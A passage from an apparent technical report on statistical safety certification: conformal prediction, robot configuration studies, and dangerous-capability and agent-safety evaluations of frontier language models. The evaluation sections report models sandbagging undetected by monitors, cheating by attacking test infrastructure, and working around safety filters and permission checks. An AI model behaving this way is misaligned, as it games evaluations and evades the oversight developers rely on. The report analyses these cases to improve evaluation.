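The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the evaluator might have drawn. With 99 cases, the coverage from one particular set typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points and has a 6% chance of being below 85%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 cases, which usually keeps coverage between 88% and 92%. A certificate needs a stated confidence instead of an average, and Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, shows how to get one. An evaluator with 99 cases who wants 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90% has to use the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th.

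### Safe, unsafe or both

Suppose the outcome is whether a run of some system ends safely, and a second model predicts this from the conditions. The score of an outcome is 1 minus its predicted probability. If the cut-off is 0.8, the set contains every outcome with a predicted probability of at least 20%. A run with a predicted 95% chance of being safe gets the set {safe}, one at 60% gets {safe, unsafe}, and one at 10% gets {unsafe}. If the predictor is very accurate, the cut-off can be below 0.5, and some sets are then empty.

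The guarantee covers only the average over all runs, so the three sets are not equivalent to the labels certified safe, unknown and certified unsafe. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 runs end unsafely and the guarantee permits an error rate of 5%, or 50 errors. A predictor that gives every run the set {safe} meets the guarantee, because it makes exactly 50 errors, one on each unsafe run.

Vovk measured a milder version of this problem on a spam filter, with 999 emails for calibration and 1,000 for testing. With a target error rate of 5%, the prediction sets left out the correct label for 3.64% of legitimate emails and 9.06% of spam, averaged over eight repetitions.

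Calibrating each outcome separately fixes this. To decide whether "unsafe" belongs in a set, the evaluator compares that label's score only with the scores of calibration runs that were unsafe. With 50 such runs and a 5% error rate, the cut-off is the 49th smallest of their scores. On average, at most 5% of unsafe runs then get a set that omits "unsafe". In Vovk's test, this brought the error rates to 5.10% for email and 5.15% for spam, but the share of messages with both labels in their set rose from 0.41% to 1.15%.

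An operator who sees the set {safe} wants to know how likely the run is to be unsafe after all. That still depends on the base rate, the share of all runs that are unsafe. In the following invented example, 5% of unsafe runs and 80% of safe runs get the set {safe}:

| Unsafe runs in 1,000 | Unsafe runs with the set {safe} | Safe runs with the set {safe} | Unsafe share of all runs with the set {safe} |
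|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 760 | 0.3% |
| 500 | 25 | 400 | 5.9% |
| 900 | 45 | 80 | 36% |

The 5% limit holds in every row, as long as the unsafe runs in use resemble those in the calibration data. It limits the share of unsafe runs that get the set {safe}, but a certificate for the runs with that set would need to limit the share of them that are unsafe. Even a predictor that ignores the conditions can meet the 5% limit by giving the set {safe} to a random 5% of all runs. The unsafe share among those runs is then the base rate.

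### Coverage within a group

Averages over groups hide differences in the same way. If coverage is 95% in a group with nine-tenths of the cases and 45% in a group with the remaining tenth, the overall coverage is

$$0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 45\% = 90\%$$

Statisticians use "marginal coverage" for coverage over all cases and "conditional coverage" for coverage among cases with particular features. In Vovk's spam test, the error rate before any correction was 6.70% for messages with few dollar signs and 2.86% for those with many.

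Mondrian conformal prediction calculates a separate cut-off for each group, using only that group's calibration cases. In a region report, the groups would be the regions. The evaluator has to define them without looking at the calibration scores, to avoid selection bias.

Each group then needs enough cases of its own. With only eight cases and a 10% error rate, the cut-off should be the ninth smallest score, but there are only eight, so it is set to infinity and every outcome goes into the set. The minimum is 9 cases for an error rate of 10%, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. Meeting the minimum only makes an informative set possible. Vovk advises against groups with fewer than about 100 cases, and coverage still varies a lot at that size. If 20 groups have 99 cases each and the target is 90%, there is a 71% chance that coverage in at least one group is below 85%.

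Calibrating on the unsafe runs within each group takes far more data. If 5% of runs are unsafe, an evaluator needs about 2,000 runs per group to collect 100 unsafe ones.

### Why no method can cover every point

If the groups kept getting smaller, the guarantee would eventually have to hold for each exact combination of conditions. Vovk proved that no useful method can provide such a guarantee on a continuous space without assumptions about the data. His proof builds on a result by Lei and Wasserman, who had introduced their own method in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012).

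The reason is that an exact value, such as a speed of 24.3718 mph, practically never appears in the calibration data. A system could behave differently in a tiny interval around that speed, and a finite sample would probably miss it. A method that must be right at that exact speed, whatever the truth is, has to allow for every outcome. For a safe/unsafe outcome and a 5% error rate, Vovk's theorem implies that the prediction set must contain "unsafe" at least 95% of the time at almost every such point, even if the system never fails, so the method could output {safe} alone at most 5% of the time. For numerical outcomes such as stopping distance, the average length of the prediction interval is infinite.

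The theorem does not apply to conditions that recur exactly, such as a setting with three positions. It also does not apply if the evaluator assumes that similar conditions give similar results, as in Part-X.

A natural compromise is to demand coverage for every group above a certain size. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, consider a doctor who wants 95% coverage in every group that includes at least 10% of patients. The simple solution is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Errors then affect at most 0.5% of patients, and even if all of these are in one group with 10% of patients, the error rate there is 5%. But 99.5% intervals can be much wider than 95% ones, and Barber and colleagues prove that essentially no method can do better.

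A limited list of groups is feasible. The number of groups the data can support depends on the list's VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that its groups can divide in every possible way. If each group is a sphere in a space with $d$ axes, containing the patients similar to some central patient, the VC dimension is only $d+1$. Barber and colleagues show that intervals close to the best of their type are possible when the VC dimension is small compared with the number of calibration cases in the smallest group.

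Mondrian groups cannot overlap, so a driver cannot ask for coverage both "at night" and "in rain" without splitting these into separate combinations. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, remove this restriction. Their cut-off varies from case to case, and for a list of groups it is a sum of adjustments, one for each group the case belongs to. They prove that coverage in each listed group $G$ lies between

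$$1-\alpha \quad\text{and}\quad 1-\alpha+\frac{\text{number of groups}}{(n+1)\,P(G)}$$

where $P(G)$ is the group's share of cases. With ten groups, 4,999 calibration cases and a 10% error rate, a group with a tenth of the cases has a coverage of 90% to 92%. For a group with a hundredth of the cases, the upper limit exceeds 100%, so the formula does not rule out sets that are much larger than necessary. A randomized version of the method hits 90% exactly.

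The same method maintains coverage under some changes in the deployment profile. If the listed groups include night driving, coverage holds for a courier who drives mostly at night, provided the courier's night driving resembles the night driving in the calibration data. Gibbs and colleagues' method can also handle shifts that nobody specified in advance, but it then estimates the coverage under each shift instead of keeping it at 90%.

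### Setting a threshold for abstaining

A system could act only when its predicted risk is below a threshold and otherwise abstain, for example by passing the case to a person. Two methods related to conformal prediction can set the threshold.

Angelopoulos and Bates present conformal risk control as an extension of the basic method. It replaces the error rate with the average of any bounded loss that can only fall as the rule becomes stricter. Here the loss is 1 if the system acts and the result is unsafe, and 0 otherwise. With a limit of $\alpha$, the evaluator picks the most permissive threshold for which

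$$\frac{\text{unsafe actions}+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 999 calibration cases and a limit of 1%, the method allows nine unsafe actions. The limit applies to all cases, including those where the system abstained. If the system acted in only 100 cases and nine of those actions were unsafe, it would meet the limit even though 9% of its actions were unsafe.

An evaluator can limit the failure rate among the actions themselves with the method from *Learn then Test* (2021). Conformal risk control does not apply because this rate can rise or fall as the threshold becomes stricter. For each threshold on a list, Learn-then-Test uses the calibration data to test the hypothesis that the failure rate is too high. It keeps the thresholds for which it can reject that hypothesis, with a correction for multiple tests. One such correction is to test the thresholds in a fixed order and stop at the first one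 that does not pass.

Suppose the limit is 1% of actions, the confidence is 95%, and there are 3,000 calibration cases:

| Threshold | Actions | Unsafe actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 400 | 0 | Passes |
| Medium | 700 | 1 | Passes |
| Loose | 1,200 | 9 | Does not pass |

The evaluator chooses the medium threshold, so the system acts in 23% of cases. The loose threshold fails the test even though its observed failure rate of 0.75% is below the limit, because passing allows at most six failures in 1,200 actions.

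The result is a certificate of safety under expected use. With 95% confidence, at most 1% of the system's actions are unsafe, as long as the cases keep coming from the same distribution. The certified region contains every case whose predicted risk is below the threshold. Only the predictor defines the region's borders, so a buyer cannot describe them as a range of speeds or a type of road. Assessors for language models create the same kind of region.

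### Which shape can a robot safely take?

*Which Configuration Can Do the Job?* (Bray and Cheng, November 2026) uses conformal prediction to give robots three verdicts much like those of a region report. The study simulates robots made of square, four-wheeled modules that can dock together, split up or join another team. Before a robot changes shape, it has to know which shapes can do the next job.

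Testing a modular robot only in its current shape is not enough, because strong modules compensate for weak ones. In one example, where a wheel gets only half its voltage, a six-module robot still achieves 99.6% of the commanded diagonal motion, but the faulty module alone achieves 87.1%.

A neural network estimates the condition of every module from a 12-second test drive by the robot. A simulator assembles each possible shape from these modules and predicts how well it would move in ten directions, compared with a faultless robot of the same shape. The method subtracts a safety margin from each prediction to get a lower bound. If the bound meets the job's requirement, the verdict is "certified". If only the prediction meets it, the verdict is "test first", and if neither does, the verdict is "refused". "Refused" is a weaker verdict than "certified unsafe" would be, because it rests on the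 prediction alone, without an upper bound.

A single test drive leads to hundreds of decisions, so the risk of error adds up as it does across regions. Bray and Cheng therefore calibrate on whole episodes, each made up of one test drive and all the decisions that follow from it. An episode's score is its worst over-prediction, relative to the uncertainty of that prediction. With 100 calibration episodes and a 10% error rate, the 91st smallest score sets the margin. There is then at least a 90% chance that all the bounds in a new episode are correct, whichever shape the robot picks.

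Bray and Cheng fixed the analysis plan before they saw any results. They compared the method with CapXfer, their own earlier method, on hard cases, which contain a faulty wheel or are close to the requirement:

| Result | New method | CapXfer |
|---|---|---|
| Capable shapes certified, hard cases | 95.3% | 84.7% |
| Incapable shapes certified, hard cases | 0.21% | 3.22% |
| Capable faulty modules certified when alone | 72.8% | 51.8% |
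| Incapable faulty modules certified when alone | 0.12% | 0.99% |
| Episodes with at least one unsafe certificate | 0.95% | 2.86% |

The new method ran on 1,050 episodes and CapXfer on 210, with only 40 in common, so their results are not fully comparable.

The 0.95% is far below the 10% limit, but the calibration directly controls only the share of episodes in which at least one bound is too high. That share was 12.5%, slightly above the nominal 10%, which is not unusual with only 100 calibration episodes. Most of these errors changed no decision because the true capability was still above the requirement.

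Some predictions also depend on a model of the motors, because they involve wheel speeds that the test drive never reached. Bray and Cheng tested what happens when that model is badly wrong, using simpler certificates that are told which wheels are faulty. Without a calibrated margin, 34.5% of episodes contained an unsafe certificate, compared with 1.2% with one. The calibrated version also certified few of the capable shapes, which they suspect is due to an error in how they built it. When training used robots with at most six modules and testing used nine or ten, 81.2% of the bounds in hard cases were correct, below the planned minimum of 85%, but only 1.7% of episodes contained an unsafe certificate.

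### Forecasting an obstacle for a whole run

*Certify, Then Select* (Moroncelli and Roveda, November 2026) applies whole-episode calibration to moving obstacles. It uses diffusion policies, which are robot controllers that learn from demonstrations and generate short sequences of actions by removing noise from random numbers. The policies are frozen, with no retraining when a new obstacle appears.

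Their method, CAST, draws eight action sequences from the policy at each decision. It certifies a sequence if the robot's predicted path stays clear of the obstacle's predicted path by a safety margin. It then executes the certified sequence most likely to complete the task, according to a learned model. If none is certified, it falls back on a correction or braking.

The conformal part sets the margin for the obstacle forecast. Each recorded obstacle episode gets one score, its largest forecast error relative to a fixed scale, and the usual quantile of these scores determines the margins. Moroncelli and Roveda tested them in 200 simulated episodes per setting, in which a robot arm moves a can past a slow obstacle. They also tested a standard safety filter, which edits the policy's action instead of choosing among several:

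| Margins | Forecast left its margin, CAST | Forecast left its margin, filter | Task completed safely, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole episode, 50% error rate | 40.0% | 41.5% | 69% |
| Whole episode, 20% error rate | 16.5% | 18.5% | 67% |
| Whole episode, 5% error rate | 4.5% | 5.5% | 64% |
| Each step, 1% error rate | 56.5% | 62.5% | 70% |

The last row shows why calibrating each step is not enough. A forecast that is within its margin 99% of the time at each step still falls outside it at least once in more than half of all episodes. Meeting the 5% target for whole episodes required margins 30% wider, and CAST completed slightly fewer tasks.

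CAST had no collisions in any of these settings, but the theorem guarantees much less. It limits the probability of a violation to the forecast's error rate plus the probability that the robot's own movement deviates from its prediction by more than the remaining clearance. The second probability was not calibrated, and at the 5% setting such deviations occurred in 12% of CAST's episodes, so the theoretical limit is about 17%. Counting collisions gives a tighter limit for this one setting, since 200 episodes without a collision give 95% confidence that the collision rate is below 1.5%.

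In a separate simulation, a wheeled robot shared a corridor with a crossing pedestrian. When the robot used whole-episode margins and certified braking as its fallback, no contact occurred during a certified step. All 50 contacts came after the robot had stopped, when the certificate no longer applied.

The theorem also assumes that the hazard's motion does not depend on the robot's. Pedestrians may step aside for a robot or stop to look at it, so recordings of them near a robot running one controller may not be exchangeable with encounters with a robot running another.

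## Capability and agent-safety evaluations: ruled in, ruled out or undecided

Conformal prediction needs calibration cases with known outcomes. Developers of language models have no such cases for the harms that worry them most, such as someone making a biological weapon with a model's help. Instead, they test whether a model has the abilities those harms would require.

A capability threshold describes an ability that would call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, produce known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of the few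 hundred leading specialists who can develop new weapons. Anthropic calls these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the reports it publishes about testing new models.

OpenAI calls its levels High and Critical. According to the definitions quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a Critical one opens a new kind of route.

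No test measures a threshold directly, so an evaluator has to choose tasks that stand in for the ability and decide what to conclude from each possible score.

### Why a test needs two cut-offs

A low score on a multiple-choice test about laboratory problems is strong evidence that a model would be of little use at a lab bench, where nobody supplies a list of possible answers. A high score leaves it largely undecided whether the model would be useful there, because real laboratory work involves much more than picking an answer.

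A much harder test can instead rule the ability in, but not out. If beginners complete real laboratory work with a model's help, the model clearly has some of the ability, but more skilled people might succeed with it even where beginners fail.

Evaluators need a "rule-out" cut-off, below which a system is very unlikely to have the ability being tested, and a "rule-in" cut-off, above which it is very likely to have it. Scores in between leave the question open. With only one cut-off, evaluators would have to count these scores as evidence for or against the ability.

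*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) made these cut-offs part of a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. One of its 28 criteria is that developers say whether a test could provide strong evidence that a model has or lacks a capability of concern. For full credit, they must also give the score ranges that would count as such evidence, justify them and state whether they set them before or after running the test. A developer who sets a cut-off after seeing the score can always choose one that gives the result they prefer.

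The standard illustrates this with an imaginary test of laboratory troubleshooting, on which novices with an undergraduate science education score 60%:

| Score | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Below 60% | Strong evidence against the capability of concern |
| 60% or more | Some evidence for it, which calls for further tests |

This test can rule the capability out but cannot rule it in. One weakness, noted in the example, is that about 30% of the questions cover techniques that most misuse would not involve. In an extreme case, a model that answered 80% of the relevant questions correctly and none of the others would score 56%, and the developer would wrongly rule the capability out.

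Chance adds another band of uncertainty. Suppose the test has 100 questions drawn from a large pool. An evaluator can be 95% confident that a model's true score is below 60% only if it gets 51 or fewer right, and above 60% only if it gets 69 or more right. If it gets between 52 and 68 right, the evaluator can't tell which row of the table applies.

STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A developer can meet every criterion with a poor test, as long as the report lets readers see that the test is poor.

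### What three model reports left out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports are from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and the models are now old. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report and another eight were partly met. No report met the remaining seven. Documentation also varied from test to test. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another, while the Gemini report met at most 5 of 19 for any test.

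None of the three stated what results would have falsified its conclusions, for example "we would have assigned the higher risk level if the model had beaten experts on four of these six tests". Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how the results would combine into a verdict. Without such a statement, readers cannot tell whether any realistic result would have changed the conclusion. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole. They suggest that developers publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk, without binding themselves to it.

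The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which shows progress but not how dangerous the model is. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. Scoring below experts is a natural cut-off for ruling out expert-level knowledge, so none of the six tests could clearly rule it out. However, the experts had taken a harder version of one test than the model had.

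Small changes to a test can also hide progress. On a single-answer virology test, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. When the models later had to select all the correct answers to each question, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling.

Three reports from a few months of 2025 are weak evidence of current practice, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. The 2026 template in *Evaluation Cards* includes a question about what would falsify a claim, but the question applies to trends and forecasts.

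### Why a failed test proves less than a passed one

A model that completes a task can do it, but if a model fails, it may lack the ability or the evaluator may not have brought it out. Getting the best performance from a model is called elicitation, and it can involve better prompts, more tools, more computation, repeated attempts or extra training.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that evaluators initially see a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that models without the ability pass the test 5% of the time:

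| Elicitation | Chance that a capable model passes | Chance that the model is capable if it passes | Chance that the model is capable if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| Weak | 40% | 89% | 39% |

Weak elicitation hardly changes what a pass means, but it makes a failure nearly eight times less reassuring.

Weak elicitation does occur in practice. In its policy change log, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its 2024 tests lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated the models.

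Outside reviewers raised a similar concern about a newer model in *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. In a test on designing RNA sequences, people had two to three hours, while the model had a budget of one million tokens (pieces of text), worth about $50. The reviewers estimate that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. They recommend that Anthropic give the model more computation or show how its score changes with the budget. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, a low result cannot rule out the ability.

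A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes tests in which the company pushed GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to evade monitoring. Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors detecting it. Monitoring a model's written reasoning is therefore not enough to rule out sandbagging, although the tests do not show that Astra sandbags on its own, because OpenAI had asked for this behaviour.

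All of these problems make a model look less capable than it is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that most AI risk evaluations tend to underestimate worst-case risks. It also cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 deployed AI systems, a wider search than all but a few evaluators can carry out.

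A pass can also mislead if the model has already seen the answers. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known software flaws. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the training data might have contained material from the test, so the company built a new one from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. On the new test, Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

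### The inability argument

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it could not cause a given harm even if a determined user had it without any safeguards. This is an inability argument, and it has five steps:

1. To cause the harm, someone would need the model to do a certain task.
2. Any model that can do the task would pass a certain test.
3. The evaluators brought out the model's full ability on the test.
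4. The model failed the test.
5. So the model cannot do the task, and nobody can use it to cause the harm.

If the first four steps are true, the conclusion follows. The developer does not have to predict who will use the model or show that the safeguards work, and the argument holds even if someone steals the model. In a region report, the argument could support a "safe" label for this one harm across many kinds of users and requests. It would not cover regions where the model has better tools than it had in the test, because tools can add abilities.

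The first two steps rest on judgement. There may be a route to the harm that nobody thought of, and the test may require something that the real task does not. The third step is only as reliable as the elicitation, which nobody can prove to be complete. Later improvements, such as further training, can also undermine it.

The fourth step fails once models become capable enough. Anthropic's policy anticipates this when it covers the risk that AI systems sabotage the organizations that use them. Anthropic accepts that the case for safety may at first rely heavily on the systems' limited capabilities, but expects later cases to need other evidence, such as monitoring, restrictions on access and tests of whether models tend to deceive.

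When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy in February, it explained that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer use these tests to make a strong case that the risk is low. Passing them does not make a strong case that the risk is high either, and Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

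### What developers concluded in 2026

Developers' verdicts in 2026 often came with doubts:

| Month | Model | Threshold | Developer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Automating AI research | Not reached, but increasingly hard to rule out |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 | CB-2 | Not reached, but much less clearly than for earlier models |
| August | Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Cannot be ruled out |
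| September | Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Reached |
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-2 | Not reached, with some uncertainty |
| November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | CB-2 | Not reached |

Astra moved from "undecided" to "ruled in" between its two entries. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach the Critical level. It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. On August 7, after a few days of tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra.

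Before it had a firmer result, OpenAI isolated the test environments, strengthened protection of the model's weights, extended its monitoring and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. Further tests followed, including some in which experts had the model look for flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. It released the model two days later because it judged that the new safeguards reduced the risk enough. So a developer can rule in a dangerous capability and still consider a particular form of deployment safe.

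Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and acknowledges "some uncertainty" in that judgement. In June, Anthropic had made a stronger claim about the previous version, Mythos 5, which it thought could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 verdict agree that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but they point out that the verdict may rest on fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemical weapons, and that Anthropic disclosed no third-party check of this part of its assessment. None of the weapons verdicts has a stated confidence level, so they are expert judgements and would not qualify as certificates in a region report.

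The evidence on Mythos 5.2 was mixed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model to work on difficult biological problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still made frequent errors of judgement, such as overestimating how new a minor variation was. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but asks what higher number would have changed it. Reed and colleagues found the same gap in the reports from 2025.

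Mowshowitz also disagrees with Anthropic about the threshold for the automation of AI research. The evaluation organization METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Anthropic's policy sets one of its limits at a doubling of the rate of progress, but it defines progress as growth in the overall capabilities of AI, not the productivity of researchers. It also does not treat the threshold as crossed if AI's contribution merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. Even if both figures measured the same thing, the question would be undecided, because METR's estimate is just below 2 but could be as high as 3. Better measurements alone would not settle this disagreement, because it is partly about what to measure.

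### What changed in Anthropic's policy

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to having specific safeguards in place if a model reached a given level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it also committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy kept yes/no thresholds. Version 3.4, from July 2026, still lists four and requires Anthropic's regular risk reports to discuss whether its models have crossed them. The larger change is in what a developer must show after a model crosses one. For future levels of capability, the policy replaces fixed lists of safeguards, which Anthropic found too rigid, with a "strong argument" that the risk is low. Anthropic also separated the measures it will take on its own from those it recommends for the whole industry.

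Anthropic started to move away from fixed tests in October 2024, when version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced prespecified evaluations with a requirement to show that a model is far enough from the capability thresholds. It made the change because its most accurate tests were changing too often for its board to approve them in advance.

Ambiguous test results were only one reason for version 3. Anthropic also cites slow government action and the difficulty of meeting the highest security requirements alone. It also argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Better tests would help with the ambiguity but not with the other problems.

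The thresholds also change. Anthropic revised the one for new weapons in May 2026 and the one for automated research in April and July. Two verdicts of "not reached" can therefore refer to different thresholds, so a reader comparing them has to check which version of the policy applied to each.

### One model, several deployment regions

The newest models already come with different rules for different users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model in two configurations, and OpenAI varies access to Astra in a similar way:

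| Configuration | Users | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | General public | Strong restrictions in biology and cybersecurity |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Approved organizations in biomedical research and cybersecurity | Fewer restrictions in those fields |
| Astra, standard access | General public | Refusals, filters and monitoring |
| Astra, higher-risk accounts | Users whom OpenAI considers a higher risk | Refusals of a broader range of requests |
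| Astra, Daybreak Blue | Selected users who do defensive security work | Access to advanced cybersecurity capabilities |

A region report would treat the two Claude configurations as separate regions, defined by user and safeguards. Both have the same underlying abilities, so one verdict on CB-2 covers them, but whether the safeguards prevent misuse is a separate question for each.

To rule out an ability, an evaluator should test the configuration with the fewest restrictions. If Mythos cannot do a task, neither can Fable, unless Fable has better tools. A failure by Fable does not rule out the ability in Mythos, because Fable may only have refused. The evaluator still has to test Fable with its safeguards on to find out whether the public version is safe. McCaslin and colleagues warn that developers who publish only results with safeguards make a model look less dangerous than it would be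 if someone bypassed them.

Both companies say which configuration produced their results. The Mythos 5.1 system card lists the version used in each test, and OpenAI states that Astra's results on exploiting software flaws come from Daybreak Blue access, not the standard product.

A refusal rate for single requests cannot show that a system is safe against persistent attackers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cybersecurity help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, however, and filters or account monitoring may stop an attacker earlier.

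### Agent tests and inconclusive results

Agent-safety evaluations examine what a system does when it is able to act, as well as what it can do. In one of OpenAI's tests, agents working on extremely hard security tasks had an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. The usual cybersecurity safeguards were not active, and OpenAI notes that the figures do not describe normal use. The results show that Sol often tried to cheat under these conditions and are evidence that Astra does not do so often, though how low a rate they can support for Astra depends on the number of tests.

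Rare behaviour is hard to find before release. When Anthropic monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around safety filters or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of cases. At a rate of 0.01%, 300 tests would have a 3% chance of including at least one such case. An evaluator would need almost 30,000 tests for a 95% chance.

A clear test score does not always settle the question. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an online influence campaign. The model scored in the range associated with the company's threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as "inconclusive". The test appeared to have reached its ceiling, and it measured effects on simulated people, who may be easier or harder to persuade than real ones.

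These are good reasons not to rule the capability in. But Anthropic knew before the test that the people would be simulated. If a high score could not have ruled the capability in, the company could have said so in advance, as STREAM recommends. Without such a statement, readers cannot tell whether a developer would have been equally sceptical of a low score.

Missing records can also make an agent test inconclusive. In an invented example, an evaluator runs an agent 200 times and tolerates a failure rate of up to 5%. The agent breaks a safety rule in 2 runs and behaves well in 180. In the other 18, the log is missing or the test environment crashed. The failure rate across all 200 runs could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, so the evaluator can't tell whether it is within the limit.

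| Assumption about the 18 runs | Failures | Label at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All were safe | 2 of 200 (1%) | Certified safe |
| All broke the rule | 20 of 200 (10%) | Certified unsafe |

The label depends entirely on 18 runs that nobody can judge because their records are missing, so the region is unknown, or "unresolved" in Reynolds's terms. Leaving them out would give a failure rate of 1.1% and a "safe" label, but that is justified only if the records went missing for reasons unrelated to the agent's behaviour. This condition may not hold, because an agent that deletes files it should not touch might also delete its own log.

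## Predicting where a language model will fail

A capability test can show that a model is able to do a kind of task, but a user also wants to know whether it will succeed on a particular request. For a physical system, nearby test results help with this kind of prediction. A car that brakes in time at 24 and at 26 mph will almost certainly do so at 25, and Part-X relies on this similarity when it predicts results at untested points.

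Text has no natural distance of this sort. "What is 17 × 24?" and "What is 17^24?" differ by one character, but the second is far harder to work out without a calculator. Software can convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. But prompts with similar meanings can still get different results, as the experiment with prompt formats on LLaMA-2-13B showed. People are also poor at predicting how a model will do. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which people predicted GPT-4's successes only slightly better than chance.

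How easily users can avoid an AI system's failures depends on the pattern of those failures. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six hypothetical self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5%. One does badly on winding roads and another in fog, so passengers can avoid those conditions. Two more are affected by both winding roads and fog. The last two fail in patterns too irregular for a simple rule to predict. The paper recommends using systems only where they are predictably safe, and rejecting a request when its estimated probability of harm is too high.

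Researchers have made such estimates for language models by replacing physical axes with a second model's predictions, ratings of what a task demands, or the time a person would need to do it.

### Assessors and the predictably valid region

An assessor learns from a record of questions that a model answered correctly or incorrectly. Before the model answers a new question, the assessor estimates the probability that the answer will be correct. The operator picks a threshold and sends every question whose estimate falls below it elsewhere, for example to a person.

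PredictaBoard is a benchmark for predicting where a language model will fail. It scores each model together with the assessor that predicts its failures, because an assessor that always predicts failure would be perfectly accurate for a model that always fails. Its main tool is the accuracy-rejection curve. To draw it, the evaluator gradually raises the threshold for accepting a question and records the share of questions rejected and the model's accuracy on the rest. The predictably valid region is the share of questions that the operator can keep while the error rate among them stays within a chosen tolerance.

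For each of 41 models, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained 12 simple assessors to predict from the text of a question alone whether the model would answer it correctly. The training questions were part of MMLU-Pro, a set of 11,383 exam-style questions. Most of the 492 assessors did about as well as guessing, and the best had an AUROC near 0.7. AUROC is the chance that an assessor gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

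At a tolerance of 20%, the best pairs kept many questions, but the most accurate model already answered 75% correctly without any rejection. At 10%, the region was far smaller, and at tolerances below 5% it was close to zero for every assessor. The ranking of the pairs also changed with the tolerance. On a second benchmark, BIG-Bench-Hard, which the assessors had not trained on, the regions were even smaller and different pairs did best.

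A calculation shows why an AUROC of 0.7 achieves so little at strict limits. It assumes a model that is right 75% of the time and an assessor whose scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for successes and one for failures:

| Tolerated error rate | Questions kept, AUROC 0.70 | Questions kept, AUROC 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 92% |
| 10% | 24% | 67% |
| 5% | 3% | 42% |
| 1% | 0.001% | 8% |

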